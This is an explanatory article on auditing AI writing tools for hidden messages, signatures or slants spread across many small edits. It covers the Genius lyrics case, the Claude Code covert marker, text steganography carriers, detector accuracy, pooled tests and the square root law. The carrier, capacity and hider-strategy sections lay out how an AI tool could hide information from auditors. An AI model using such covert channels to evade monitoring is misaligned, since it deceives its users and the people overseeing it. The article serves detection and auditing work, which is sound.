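# Detecting hidden patterns spread across many small text edits

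## Hidden patterns in edited text and who can look for them

When an automated writing tool, such as a grammar checker or a language model, edits a draft, many of its changes fix mistakes. Others are matters of taste, such as replacing "big" with "large", adding a comma before "and", or reordering a sentence. Readers would accept either version, so the tool is free to choose, and a tool that makes thousands of these choices could arrange them to hide a message, add a secret signature, or steadily push readers towards one opinion. Detecting such a pattern requires showing that the choices, taken together, differ from those an honest editor would have made. The subject draws on steganography, which hides the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking content, and on steganalysis, which tests whether content contains a hidden message.

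### The Genius apostrophes

A dispute over song lyrics provides a simple example of a hidden pattern. In 2016, Genius, a website where fans transcribe and annotate lyrics, suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in the information boxes above search results. Copying was hard to prove, because two people who transcribe a song correctly will write nearly the same words. So Genius hid a pattern in the apostrophes, where readers would not notice it. According to the complaint it later filed in a New York state court (Genius Media Group, 2019), the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th apostrophes in each chosen song were curly and all the others were straight. With straight apostrophes as dots and curly ones as dashes, the first 22 spell REDHANDED in Morse code.

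Between October and December 2018, Genius put this pattern into 301 randomly selected new songs. Google displayed a lyrics box for 271 of them, and 116 of those boxes (43%) had the pattern. If each apostrophe's shape were chosen by coin toss, a given song would match about once in four million tries. Typists mostly use one shape throughout, which makes an accidental match even less likely. These are a plaintiff's figures and were never tested at trial, but if they are right, the lyrics in those 116 boxes had passed through Genius's site at some point.

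The apostrophe pattern did not identify who had copied the lyrics. In *How we help you find lyrics in Google Search*, Salgar (2019), a Google product manager, replied that the company does not crawl or scrape websites for lyrics and licenses the text from other firms. According to Genius, Google traced the examples to one of those firms, LyricFind, whose chief executive denied taking lyrics from Genius. Soon after the Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in June 2019, the apostrophe pattern disappeared from Google's boxes. Genius then devised a second pattern, spelling GENIUS with two kinds of space that look identical on screen, and put the first pattern, the second, or both into separate groups of songs. Only the space pattern appeared in Google's boxes, even for songs that had been given both. Genius took this as a sign of deliberate concealment. A routine clean-up script that straightens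 every apostrophe would have the same effect, though the timing makes that explanation less likely.

The lawsuit failed because of copyright ownership, not punctuation. The lower court found that Genius owned none of the copyrights in the lyrics, which belong to songwriters and publishers, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Lawsuit Accusing Google of Stealing Millions of Song Lyrics* (2023). The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit also ruled against Genius in *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023.

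### The prisoners' problem

Genius's task was easier because it knew exactly what to look for. The classic account of someone who does not know is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons presented in 1983. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) retells it. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. A warden, Eve, reads everything they send each other and will cut them off if anything looks suspicious. Encryption alone does not help, because a scrambled letter is itself suspicious, so they need to hide the plan in a letter that looks innocent.

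Formally, such a system has three procedures. The first generates a secret key that Alice and Bob share, the second produces innocent-looking text from the key and the message, and the third uses the key to recover the message from the text. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), Eve only has to decide whether an object is ordinary or has something hidden in it. She can do this only to the extent that the two kinds of object differ statistically.

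When a tool edits someone else's text, the tool takes Alice's role, and Bob is anyone who has the key and can access the published text. The author delivers the letter without having agreed to carry a hidden message. The warden is the auditor, who tests an editing system for hidden patterns. The tool has less room to hide a message than Alice does because it can only alter a letter that somebody else wrote. Yan and colleagues sort such alterations into changes of format (spaces, punctuation, layout), changes of vocabulary (synonyms) and rewriting (paraphrase or a new sentence structure). They note that these methods hold little information and that statistical tests may detect them. Researchers have done less work on detection than on hiding. The survey covers 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and most of the detection methods have yet to be adapted to large language models.

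A free choice is a point in an edit where two or more options would be equally acceptable to the reader. The carrier is the feature of the text that holds the pattern, and the key determines which option counts as a match at each free choice. In the Genius case, every apostrophe was a free choice, its shape was the carrier, and the list of positions was the key.

Suppose a tool's edits contain 400 places where it could write either "although" or "though", and honest editors pick each word half the time. The baseline is the distribution of edits an honest editor would make to the same texts. For *n* independent choices with probability *p*, the average count is *np* and the standard deviation (the typical distance of a chance result from that average) is √(*np*(1−*p*)). Here the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 10. If the tool wrote "although" 230 times, its count is three standard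 deviations above the baseline average, a z-score of 3. An honest editor would score that high roughly once in 700 tests, so that is the false alarm rate (the rate at which the test accuses an honest editor) if an auditor raises the alarm at 3.

That figure depends on the assumed baseline. If honest editors prefer "although" 55% of the time, the expected count becomes 220, and the same 230 gives an unremarkable z-score of about 1. The formula also assumes that the choices are independent, but a tool that picks one word at the start of a document and keeps using it has made only one choice in that document, however often the word appears. Few documents contain 400 such places, so auditors use pooled tests that combine weak evidence from many texts.

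### Message, mark and slant

A hidden message is information that varies from text to text. For example, a tool that polishes a job applicant's cover letter could choose between "big" and "large", or "start" and "begin", so that the choices encode the applicant's account number in ones and zeros. The next applicant has a different number, so the tool would make different choices in that letter.

A mark stays the same from one text to the next. For example, a tool might put a comma before "and" in the first list of every document and leave it out of the second, whoever the author is. The Genius apostrophes were a mark, even though they spelled a word, because every chosen song had the same pattern and it conveyed only where the text came from. Some marks are public knowledge. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) describes a machine-readable signal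 that Anthropic's model Claude now embeds in much of its text and that most people can't test for.

A slant is a consistent shift in meaning or opinion. For example, an editing tool might change "the company said" to "the company claimed" in sentences about one oil firm but leave "said" alone in sentences about a competitor. The slant influences ordinary readers, so it needs no secret key or recipient who can decode it.

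These differences change what an auditor should do. A mark repeats, so comparing many documents can expose it. Messages differ from one document to the next, so the auditor has to test whether the choices as a whole depart from the baseline, without knowing what they might spell. A slant is visible in the text, but each edit can be defended on its own ("claimed" is a good word), so the auditor can detect it only by noticing uneven treatment.

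### Where a pattern can come from

An auditor can't tell from a high z-score who or what caused the pattern. The provider, the company that runs the tool, may have built it in. An attacker may have altered the model without the provider's knowledge, perhaps by tampering with its training data. Training may have given the model a habit that nobody chose. The pattern may also be due to chance. An auditor who checks 1,000 unrelated features of a tool with no hidden pattern, and flags z-scores of 3 or more, should expect one or two false alarms.

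People easily mistake a habit that a model learned in training for a deliberate pattern. In 2025, the company Rumi Technologies found that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were putting narrow no-break spaces, which look like normal spaces on screen, into their longer answers. Rumi suspected a watermark. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* recounts that OpenAI told Rumi the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", a training method that rewards a model for good outputs. A user on OpenAI's community forum later reported the same spaces from gpt-5-chat and had begun telling the model not to use them.

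Aragon Research thought the systematic placement of the special spaces pointed to something non-random. That is probably right, but a model that had learned a habit of putting them in certain positions would do so as regularly as a model programmed to. The text alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, though OpenAI's training records might be.

### Whether any deployed tool has done this

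A limited search in December 2026 found no public evidence that a deployed writing tool has hidden an undeclared message in its edits. This is weak evidence that no tool has done so, partly because the search was small and partly because a competent hider would leave little to report.

The closest case the search found is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model. In June 2026 Thereallo (2026) showed that the program could write a marker into the background instructions sent with those requests by changing the shape of an apostrophe and the format of the date. Ars Technica (2026) reported that the marker flagged the user's time zone, the use of a proxy (a go-between server) and possible links to Chinese AI laboratories. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* cites the discoverer as saying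 that the release notes did not mention the marker and that Anthropic had scrambled the code so that a simple text search would miss it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed the feature and called it an experiment from March against unauthorised resellers and distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's outputs.

This was an undeclared message, since it varied with the user's set-up, and it used carriers that copy editors handle every day. But the program sent it to the company inside a prompt, and it did not alter text that a user had written and asked the tool to improve. It shows that a major provider was willing to put a covert typographic signal into a widely used product, so it is not far-fetched that a provider could hide one in its customers' prose. Whether any provider has done so is unknown.

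### Four positions of access

How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on what the auditor can see.

A teacher, a publisher or a curious reader usually has only the final texts, which mix the author's choices with the tool's and don't show who made which. Odd characters can still be found, because a computer distinguishes spaces that look alike to a person, and anyone with the key can check for the pattern it defines. Genius needed only the final texts in Google's boxes because it had written the pattern itself. Without a key, the mixing makes a pattern much harder to detect. If the tool that wrote "although" 30 times too often in 400 choices edited texts whose authors made another 3,600 such choices, split evenly between the two options, the surplus would still be 30. But the standard deviation across all 4,000 choices would be about 32, and the z-score would fall from 3 to just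 under 1.

Before-and-after pairs, which match the author's text with the version the tool returned, remove that dilution. Authors who keep their drafts have these pairs, and so do newsrooms whose software stores old versions. The auditor can list every change and every place where the tool could have made one but didn't, since leaving "big" alone is also a choice. But the auditor still has to guess what an honest editor would have done with the same drafts, and can't control what the drafts contain. If the tool uses "claimed" more often for one oil firm, that firm may have made more doubtful statements.

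An auditor who can submit texts to the tool can deal with this last problem by running experiments. If the auditor submits many articles twice, changing only the company's name, a persistent difference in the edits must come from the name. Submitting one text fifty times shows how much the tool varies on its own. These experiments can still miss a pattern that appears only under conditions the auditor does not think to try. Thereallo noted that the Claude Code marker was absent on a machine with no custom server address set, where the program would produce a normal apostrophe and a normal date, so an auditor who ran a thousand tests from that machine would have found nothing. A pattern in a writing tool could likewise depend on the customer's account or country, or on a phrase in the draft.

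An auditor with the provider's logs, model and keys has the fullest access. They can check whether a marking key exists, rerun old edits, and compare the probability the model gave each option with the options the tool returned. But the provider would not have the key if an attacker had altered the model, and a learned habit has no key. Nobody can find a preference for "although" by reading billions of numerical weights the way a programmer reads a line of code. The auditor must also trust that the logs are complete. Outsiders could expose the Claude Code marker because the program was on their own computers, where they could take it apart. They cannot do this with a writing tool that does its editing on the provider's servers.

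## How edits carry hidden information and what a single document reveals

### How much a free choice can hold

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A free choice between two equally likely options can hold one bit. For example, "big" could stand for yes and "large" for no. Four equally likely options can hold two bits, and *k* equally likely options can hold log₂(*k*) bits. The capacity of a text is the total over all its free choices. This is a maximum, since a tool may leave some choices unused.

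Options are seldom equally likely. Suppose honest editors write "begin" nine times out of ten and "commence" the tenth time. A tool that keeps to that ratio can hide only as much information as the entropy of the choice, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i*. Here that is 0.47 bits. Hiding more usually raises the risk of detection. The tool could hide a full bit in the same choice by writing "commence" half the time, but it would then use the word five times as often as an honest editor, and a simple count would show it.

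A 500-word text with ten two-way choices holds at most 10 bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. A 200-bit message, which is about 25 typed characters, needs at least 20 such texts. If the two options in every choice occurred in a nine-to-one ratio and the tool preserved that ratio, each text would hold 4.7 bits and the message would need 43 texts.

Some useful secrets are much shorter than that. A nine-digit account number fits into 30 bits, or three texts, and whether a customer is on some list takes one bit. A few comma changes have too little capacity to leak a long document, but they could still leak a fact about the author.

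### Characters that look the same

Ten choices per text is a deliberately low figure, and some carriers offer far more. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character computers store, includes many characters that look alike, such as the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart. It also includes zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen. A tool can swap look-alikes or insert zero-width characters without changing anything a reader sees. A 500-word text has roughly 2,500 letters, so if a third of them had a look-alike, the text could hold more than 800 bits. A tool can also add any number of zero-width characters.

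They are also the easiest carrier to expose. A short script that lists every character outside the expected set will find them all in a single document, without a baseline for comparison. A reader may also notice them without a script, when a search for a word visible on the page finds nothing because one of its letters is Cyrillic.

Some of these characters have ordinary uses. Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters, as do some emoji, and text pasted from a web page can contain stray ones. Comparing the text before and after editing shows whether the tool added them, but not why, as with the odd spaces in OpenAI's answers. Hiding a pattern this way is also unreliable because, as Yan and colleagues point out, the characters often do not survive file conversion, copying and pasting, or normalisation, in which software converts variant characters to a standard form. A publisher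 that routinely cleans its text would remove many of them without looking for a message.

### Spacing, punctuation and spelling

A tool that uses only ordinary characters can still hide information by choosing between one space and two after a full stop, between a hyphen and a dash, or between "red, white and blue" and "red, white, and blue". A 500-word text with 25 sentences has 24 gaps between them, so the choice of one space or two could hold 24 bits. Commas in lists might add a few more. Web pages normally display two ordinary spaces as one, so copying text from the published page tends to destroy the spacing pattern but keep the commas.

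Spelling variants, such as "organise" and "organize", are similar. Yan and colleagues list British and American spellings among the carriers that researchers have tried. A competent editor makes spelling consistent, so eight such words in a text offer one choice rather than eight separate bits, and the user's language setting usually determines that choice.

A tool hiding a message has to vary its choices, and that variation can be noticed. If it mixed "organise" with "organize", for example, many spelling checkers would flag the inconsistency. For all these carriers, a useful check is whether each document keeps to one form and whether editing made a consistent draft less consistent. A mark is harder to catch this way because it can use the same form every time. A tool that always puts a comma before the last "and" in a list may well be following a house style.

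### Synonyms

Software can list every space in a document more easily than it can identify interchangeable words. "Wed" can replace "marry" in "She will marry him", but "run" and "sprint" mean much the same thing on a racetrack and quite different things in a company report. A tool that swaps synonyms carelessly produces bad sentences that people notice.

Much of the older research on hiding messages in edits addressed this difficulty. Chang and Clark (2014), in *Practical Linguistic Steganography Using Contextual Synonym Substitution and a Novel Vertex Coding Method*, checked candidate synonyms against counts of short word sequences and used only those that were common in the same context. Their coding method also handled words that belong to several synonym groups. The capacity was about 2 bits per sentence, according to Ueoka, Murawaki and Kurohashi (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based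 Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model*. That would be 50 bits in a 25-sentence text.

Ueoka and colleagues replaced the hand-built synonym rules with BERT, an early language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. Their program blanked out some words in a paragraph, used BERT to find words likely to fit, and chose among them according to the message. They tested it on paragraphs from the web, with random bits as the message, and compared it with an existing method that used GPT-2, another early model, to write new text carrying a message. They then trained a detector for each method on texts labelled as containing a message or not, and acknowledged that having these labelled examples gave the detectors an unusual advantage.

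The edited texts held 0.204 bits per word, or about 100 bits in 500 words, and the detector classified 58.6% of texts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The GPT-2 texts held 1.67 bits per word, but the detector was right 81.9% of the time, even with much shorter texts. When the program blanked out fewer words, the texts held less hidden information and the edits became harder to detect. Blanking out very common words such as "the" made the text worse and also reduced how much it could hold, because these words have few good substitutes.

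These numbers are dated, and they probably overstate how much a writing tool could hide by swapping words, because a tool that has to preserve meaning has fewer words to choose from. BERT proposed words that fit the sentence, whether or not they kept its meaning. In one example "Geneva University" became "Basel University", and in another "negative political feedback" became "negative negative feedback". Crowdworkers gave the Basel sentence the highest score because it reads well, but an author who compared it with the draft would object.

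The 58.6% may reflect the damage done by swapping words rather than a hidden message, because the detector compared edited paragraphs with untouched ones. Choosing words by random message bits is much like choosing them by coin toss. A program that filled the same blanks by coin toss, with no message to hide, would have left the same traces, and the detector would have flagged it just as often.

### Sentence structure and paraphrase

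A tool can also move "yesterday" from the start of a sentence to the end, change an active verb to passive, or paraphrase the whole sentence. A text of 25 sentences would hold 25 bits if each sentence had two acceptable forms, and 75 bits if each had eight equally good paraphrases. Yan and colleagues judge that rewriting is often the least noticeable edit-based method. Its capacity is limited because each choice uses up a whole sentence.

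Checking this carrier is much harder than checking spaces. Software that analyses grammar can count passive verbs or sentences that open with a time phrase, and an unusual count may be worth following up. But nobody can list all the acceptable paraphrases of a sentence, let alone say how often an honest editor would pick each one.

A current large language model asked to polish a paragraph often writes it afresh, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it has a probability for every possible next token, so every word may be a free choice. *REED* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on new texts that language models had written to carry hidden messages. Those texts held between about 2.5 and 5.4 bits per word, and the lower rate would give 1,250 bits in 500 words. A rewriting tool should have less room than that, because the draft already settles most of what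 the next word can be. It still has far more room than a tool that only corrects commas, so the amount of text a tool rewrites is a rough guide to how much it could hide.

### Leaving the text alone

The least visible carrier is the choice of whether to edit at all. Suppose a draft contains 40 phrases that a tool could tighten, such as "in order to", and a version of the tool that hides no information changes 30% of them. Each decision has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the 40 decisions together could carry about 35 bits. The finished document would contain no odd characters or strange synonyms, because every phrase would be either the author's own or a sensible improvement.

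An auditor needs before-and-after pairs to see these decisions, because the finished document alone doesn't show them. With the pairs, the auditor can also check whether the tool treated similar cases alike. An editor that shortens "in order to" in one paragraph and leaves it in the next might be hiding information, or might just be inconsistent, as language models often are. Researchers have paid this carrier little attention, and the classification of edit-based methods by Yan and colleagues has no category for it.

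### How a detector judges one text

A detector of hidden messages scores a text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. In the standard set-up that Yan and colleagues describe, the detector receives a single finished text, without the original or the hidden message. Most published results therefore apply to an auditor with the least information.

Some older detectors used hand-picked features such as synonym frequency, including one that Xiang and colleagues published in 2014. If a text has 50 places where honest writers pick the most common synonym 80% of the time, the expected count is 40, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A tool that uses message bits to select either the most common word or a rarer one will use each about half the time, because message bits look random, especially after encryption. Its count will be near 25, more than five standard deviations too low, so one document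 is enough to detect hiding this careless.

Yan and colleagues cite methods from 2017 and 2019 that were designed to defeat such tests by choosing synonyms that keep word frequencies normal. These methods can hide less information in the same text, for the reason given by the entropy formula, but the auditor has to find some other feature to count.

Trained classifiers look for such features automatically. A developer trains a neural network on thousands of texts labelled as ordinary or message-carrying until it can separate them. Some networks process a text word by word and detect improbable next words. Others detect odd short phrases, or link words and sentences into a graph to find inconsistencies across a longer passage. Most newer detectors add a small classifier to a model such as BERT, which has already learned a good deal about language.

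All 60 detection methods in the survey by Yan and colleagues use neural networks, but only five can use large language models. One fine-tunes an open model by training it further on labelled examples. Another gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples in a prompt and asks whether a new sentence hides a message. By contrast, most of the methods that write new text around a message already work with large models.

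### What the detectors have learned to recognise

Good test scores can also be misleading because of how researchers usually build the test data. According to Yan and colleagues, 46 of the 60 methods used a collection of tweets from 2009, 43 used film reviews from 2011 and 31 used a set of news articles from 2017. The ordinary examples are human-written sentences from these collections, while the message-carrying examples are written by a language model that continues the opening words of the same sentences.

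A detector could do well on this data just by telling human writing from machine writing, without learning anything about hidden messages. An auditor who applied it to an AI writing tool might then get an alarm for every heavily edited document, whether or not it contained a hidden message. Ueoka and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They first used news articles as their ordinary texts, but noticed that the detector seemed to be relying on the difference between news and the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, so they switched to web text.

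Yan and colleagues criticize "unrealistic security evaluations" of hiding methods. Provably secure methods are shown to produce texts that match what the same model would have written with no message to hide. That doesn't guarantee that the texts would pass as ordinary human writing, and most papers on hiding methods don't ask human readers.

This criticism is fair when spies pretend to be chatting on social media. It matters less for an AI writing tool, because everyone knows that a model made the edits. The auditor needs to know whether a model hiding a message behaves differently from the same model without one, so comparing machine text with machine text is the right test.

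*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) tests a scheme designed to leave no statistical trace. Detectors built from BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) reports much the same for three detectors on texts from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Those three detectors were trained on only about 1,200 texts, so better-trained ones might do somewhat better.

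### Unfamiliar kinds of text

A detector also has to work on texts unlike those it was trained on. An auditor might train one on news articles and then need to test cover letters. Lei and colleagues tested this with tweets, film reviews and news, using five methods of generating text that carries a hidden message. They trained a BERT detector on 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 message-carrying texts from one collection and tested it on another.

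Accuracy averaged 70.7% but varied widely, even when only the training texts changed. With one hiding method, a detector trained on tweets classified 79% of film reviews correctly, while one trained on news classified 50% of the same reviews correctly.

Lei and colleagues propose REED, a method that adjusts the detector's internal representation of a text without retraining the detector. REED computes the average representations of ordinary and message-carrying texts in the training data, and uses the difference between them as a direction. Before the classifier decides, REED shifts each new text's representation further along that direction, by an amount that depends on where it already lies. Average accuracy rose only slightly, to 71.9%. The F1 score, which falls when a detector misses messages or raises false alarms, improved from 66.1% to 73.4%, mostly because the detector became less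 biased toward one answer. In the case where accuracy had been at chance, it rose to 63%.

REED didn't help with every hiding method. For iMEC, which aims to keep message-carrying text statistically close to ordinary text, average accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.1%. The strength of REED's adjustment also has to be set separately for each hiding method, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a tool hides anything is unlikely to know which method it uses.

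These results probably overstate how well detectors would do in a real audit. The texts carried several bits per word, while a light edit might carry ten bits in 500 words. They also came from old or small models, and in some cases length alone was a clue, since the ordinary tweets averaged 8 words and the message-carrying ones 10 to 12. However, the texts were very short, and a full document would give a detector more text to analyze.

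### One lightly edited document

Suppose, generously, that a detector is right 72% of the time on lightly edited documents, whether or not they carry a message. If an auditor runs it on 10,000 documents, ten of which carry a message, it will flag about seven of the ten, along with about 2,800 documents that carry none. Any one flagged document therefore almost certainly carries no message. An auditor would need a far lower false alarm rate to accuse someone based on a single document, and published detectors have much higher rates than that on light edits.

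Hidden characters are the main exception. If the edited text contains 300 zero-width characters that the original didn't, that is good evidence that the tool put them there, and the auditor can then investigate what they are for.

Ordinary word choices reveal much less. If honest editors pick each option half the time, the 500-word text with ten two-way choices has an average count of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.6. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only if all ten choices went the same way. A full 10-bit message would usually produce a split like six to four, just as an honest editor would. A tool with a fixed house style would be expected to make all ten choices the same way.

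A tool that slightly favors one of two options, choosing it 60% of the time, will typically choose it six times in a document with ten such choices. An honest editor with no preference would choose it six or more times in over a third of such documents, so an auditor can detect the bias only by pooling many documents.

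## Combining weak evidence from many documents

### How a small bias adds up

The simplest way to pool documents is to add up their counts. Suppose honest editors pick option A half the time and a suspect tool picks it with probability 1/2 + *d*. Over *n* independent choices, the tool should pick A about *nd* more times than an honest editor. Dividing this surplus by the standard deviation of the honest count, √*n*/2, gives an expected z-score of 2*d*√*n*.

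A tool that picks A 60% of the time has a *d* of 0.1. Ten choices give an expected z-score of only 0.63, but 625 choices raise it to 5. At ten choices per document, that takes 63 documents. Smaller biases need far more text. With a *d* of 0.02, the expected z-score is 0.13 after ten choices and reaches 5 only after 15,625, or about 1,560 documents. A bias one-fifth as large therefore needs 25 times as many choices. A teacher with thirty essays has little chance of finding the smaller bias, but a newspaper that puts fifty articles a day through the tool would have enough text in about a month.

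The actual z-score will fall below its expected value about half the time. An auditor who raises the alarm at 3 and collects just enough choices to expect a 3 (5,625 when *d* is 0.02) will therefore miss the bias in about half of all audits. Catching it 95% of the time requires an expected score of about 4.6, or 13,500 choices. These figures assume that the auditor fixes the number of documents in advance, since retesting whenever new ones arrive makes a false alarm more likely.

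The formula also assumes that all choices are independent, but choices within a document are often correlated. If each document has *m* choices and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of the total count grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten choices per document and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9. The 15,625 choices then provide only as much evidence as about 8,200 independent ones, and the expected z-score drops from 5 to 3.6. If the tool uses the same word throughout each document, each document contains only one independent choice, and the expected z-score drops to 1.6.

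Counts from honest tools vary more than √*n*/2 suggests, so an auditor who relies on that figure will accuse too many honest tools. It is safer to score each document and then measure how much the scores vary between documents. If documents by the same author resemble each other, the auditor may have to treat each author, rather than each document, as one observation.

### Three pooled tests

Adding up counts gives every document's choices the same weight. Whether this is the best way to pool the evidence depends on how the hider (whoever designed the pattern) spread the pattern across the documents, which the auditor doesn't know. *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) examines this problem for digital images. In its example, a suspect has many pictures on his computer, and he may have filled a few of them with hidden data or put a little in each. If the police run a detector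 on every picture, they will get many alarms even if he is innocent.

Ker assumed that the detector estimates how full each image is, as a proportion of the most it could hold, with some random error. The hider has *N* images and puts data into a fraction *r* of them, filling each of those to a proportion *p* of its capacity. The share of the total capacity in use is then *B* = *rp*. If ψ(*x*) is the probability curve of the detector's readings on untouched images, the readings for the whole collection follow a mixture of two curves:

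*f*(*x*) = (1 − *r*)ψ(*x*) + *r*ψ(*x* − *p*)

Most readings scatter around zero, but a fraction *r* scatter around *p* instead, and the auditor has to decide whether *r* is zero. The formula assumes that hidden data shifts a reading without changing the size of the errors, which Ker found to be roughly true of one common detector and less true of another.

One option is the sign test, in which the auditor counts how many readings are above zero. If nobody has hidden anything, about half should be, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The test's weakness is that it ignores how far above zero a reading is, so a completely full image adds no more to the count than one just full enough to give a positive reading every time. The hider therefore does best to fill as few images as possible.

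The auditor could instead average the readings. The expected average is *B* no matter how the hider divides the data, so the hider gains nothing by concentrating or spreading it.

The third test compares how probable the readings would be if no image held any data with how probable they would be under the mixture formula, using the values of *r* and *p* that fit best. If the second probability is many times larger than the first, that is evidence of hiding. Because this test uses the whole distribution of readings, it can detect either a slight shift in all of them or a small cluster of high ones. But the auditor has to know the error curve, and the search for the best-fitting values takes a lot of computing and can settle on the wrong ones.

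Ker proved that a hider facing the likelihood test should spread very small amounts of data evenly over every image. Numerical calculations showed that above a certain amount, around 0.1% to 0.5% of total capacity in Ker's example, the hider should instead fill a few images completely, and no compromise between the two extremes did better. Ker called the advice to concentrate the data counterintuitive, since most people would expect thin spreading to be safer.

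### Concentrated and scattered edits

Suppose a tool edits text lightly, making only ten choices per document, and forces 1% of its choices to option A. It could force all ten choices in one document out of every hundred, or scatter the forced choices across all the documents. Either way, the overall share of A rises from 50% to 50.5%, and an auditor who adds up the counts needs about 90,000 choices, or 9,000 documents, for an expected z-score of 3.

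The auditor could also count the documents in which all ten choices are A. An honest editor produces one of these in every 1,024 documents, so 500 documents should contain none or one. The tool that concentrates its forced choices would produce five or six. An honest editor would produce that many in fewer than one in 5,000 audits. 500 documents are therefore enough to detect the concentrated pattern, compared with thousands for the scattered one. Counting all-A documents is nearly useless against the scattered pattern, because it raises their frequency only from 0.98 to 1.08 per thousand.

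The advice differs because one image gave Ker's detector much more evidence than one short document gives an auditor. The detector's typical error was about 1% of an image's capacity, so hiding data at 1% of capacity in every image would shift each reading by about as much as the typical error. In a document with ten choices, scattering shifts the expected count by 0.05, while chance alone moves it by about 1.6. Longer documents, or documents edited by tools that rewrite whole paragraphs, would be closer to Ker's images.

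An auditor who doesn't know how a tool distributes its pattern should use more than one pooled test. A plain count works best for detecting a small, consistent bias. A count of extreme documents works better if the tool acts only occasionally, for example when a draft mentions a particular company.

### The image experiments

Ker tested the methods on 14,000 photographs from a stock photo disc, converted to greyscale. The hiding method, already known to be weak, replaced the last binary digit of pixel values with message bits. Each trial drew a random batch of photographs, hid data in some of them and pooled the readings of a standard detector. Ker set every alarm threshold to miss half of the batches containing hidden data, then compared the false alarm rates.

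For a single image, even one filled to capacity, that false alarm rate was about 2 in 10,000. Detecting smaller amounts of hidden data took more images. Detection was poor with 10 images at 1% of capacity, with 100 images at 0.3%, and with 1,000 images at 0.1%. It improved rapidly as batches grew beyond those sizes. Averaging was generally the best method at the sizes tested, although the likelihood test seemed likely to outperform it in very large batches. The sign test did well only when the hider had spread the data thinly.

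These false alarm rates don't apply to text. Ker's detector also occasionally made very large errors, so the average settled slowly as the batch grew. Text counts mostly avoid this problem because a document can't contain option A more times than it has choices, so a single document distorts the average less, unless it is far longer than the others. The structure of the problem does carry over to text, including how evidence accumulates and how the hider's best strategy depends on the auditor's test. Ker also warned that a detector with a small constant error gives the same results as thinly spread hiding, and this applies to text too.

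### The square root law

In Ker's three poorly detected batches, the hidden data came to about 0.1, 0.3 and 1 image's worth. Each successive batch had ten times as many images but only about three times as much hidden data. This fits the square root law, under which the amount a hider can safely conceal grows with the square root of the space available.

The law is easy to derive for edits. If a tool forces a fraction *e* of its choices towards A and makes the rest as an honest editor would, A's share is 1/2 + *e*/2. Then *d* is *e*/2, and the expected z-score is *e*√*n*. To keep the expected z-score below 2, the tool must force fewer than 2√*n* choices. That limit is 200 choices in 10,000 and 2,000 in a million. With a hundred times as much text, the tool can force only ten times as many choices, so the share it can force falls from 2% to 0.2%.

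This calculation applies to a mark or a slant, which pushes choices in one direction. The bits of a hidden message push in both directions, so they may not change the overall split where honest editors choose evenly between two words, but they do change an uneven split. If honest editors choose "begin" over "commence" nine times in ten, and a tool uses a fraction *e* of these choices to hold one bit each, the share of "begin" drops to 50% in those places and falls by 0.4*e* overall. The standard deviation of the overall share across *n* choices is 0.3/√*n*, so the size of the expected z-score is 1.33*e*√*n*.

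Keeping this below 2 leaves room for 150 bits in 10,000 choices spread over 1,000 documents, enough for five 30-bit account numbers. In 100,000 documents there would be room for fifty. A tool that put the author's account number into every cover letter would far exceed the limit.

The experimental support again comes from images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports that measurements with four detection methods, over a range of image and message sizes, all agreed closely with the law. Hiding and detection methods both improved over the next decade, so Vlasov repeated the test with newer ones in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019), a student project at Oxford. Vlasov used about 9,500 photographs by one person and 10,000 from a standard research collection, and cropped them to different sizes. Cropping can test the law because one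 large image is much like a batch of small ones.

Larger images made a message of fixed length harder to detect, but made detection easier when the message grew in proportion to the number of pixels, *N*. When the message grew with √*N*, the detector's accuracy stayed roughly constant, as the law predicts. Accuracy was slightly steadier when the message grew with √*N* log *N*, which Vlasov attributed to modern hiding methods that choose the least noticeable places. If the number of choices rose from 10,000 to a million, that version of the law would let a hider conceal 15 times as much, rather than 10 times.

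According to Vlasov, the law's original proof requires both sides to know how many items there are, and the items to be alike. The law's most important assumption is that the hiding method is imperfect, meaning it changes the statistics of what it touches. If a method leaves those statistics unchanged, the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the space available. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfect hiding in complex media such as images is unlikely ever to exist, because neither side fully knows how ordinary images vary. That argument is weaker for language models, because the software that runs a model has its exact probabilities. The law would not apply to a scheme that used those probabilities to leave no statistical trace.

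### Hiders who choose their places

Even an imperfect hider can exceed the square root law by choosing which images carry the most data. Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024), in *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, let the hider run a detector on its own images and put the most data where the detector barely reacted. The amount it could safely hide then grew as the number of images to the power 0.85, up to at least tens of thousands of images. At that rate, a hundred times as many images would allow about 50 times as much hidden data, compared with 10 times under the square root law.

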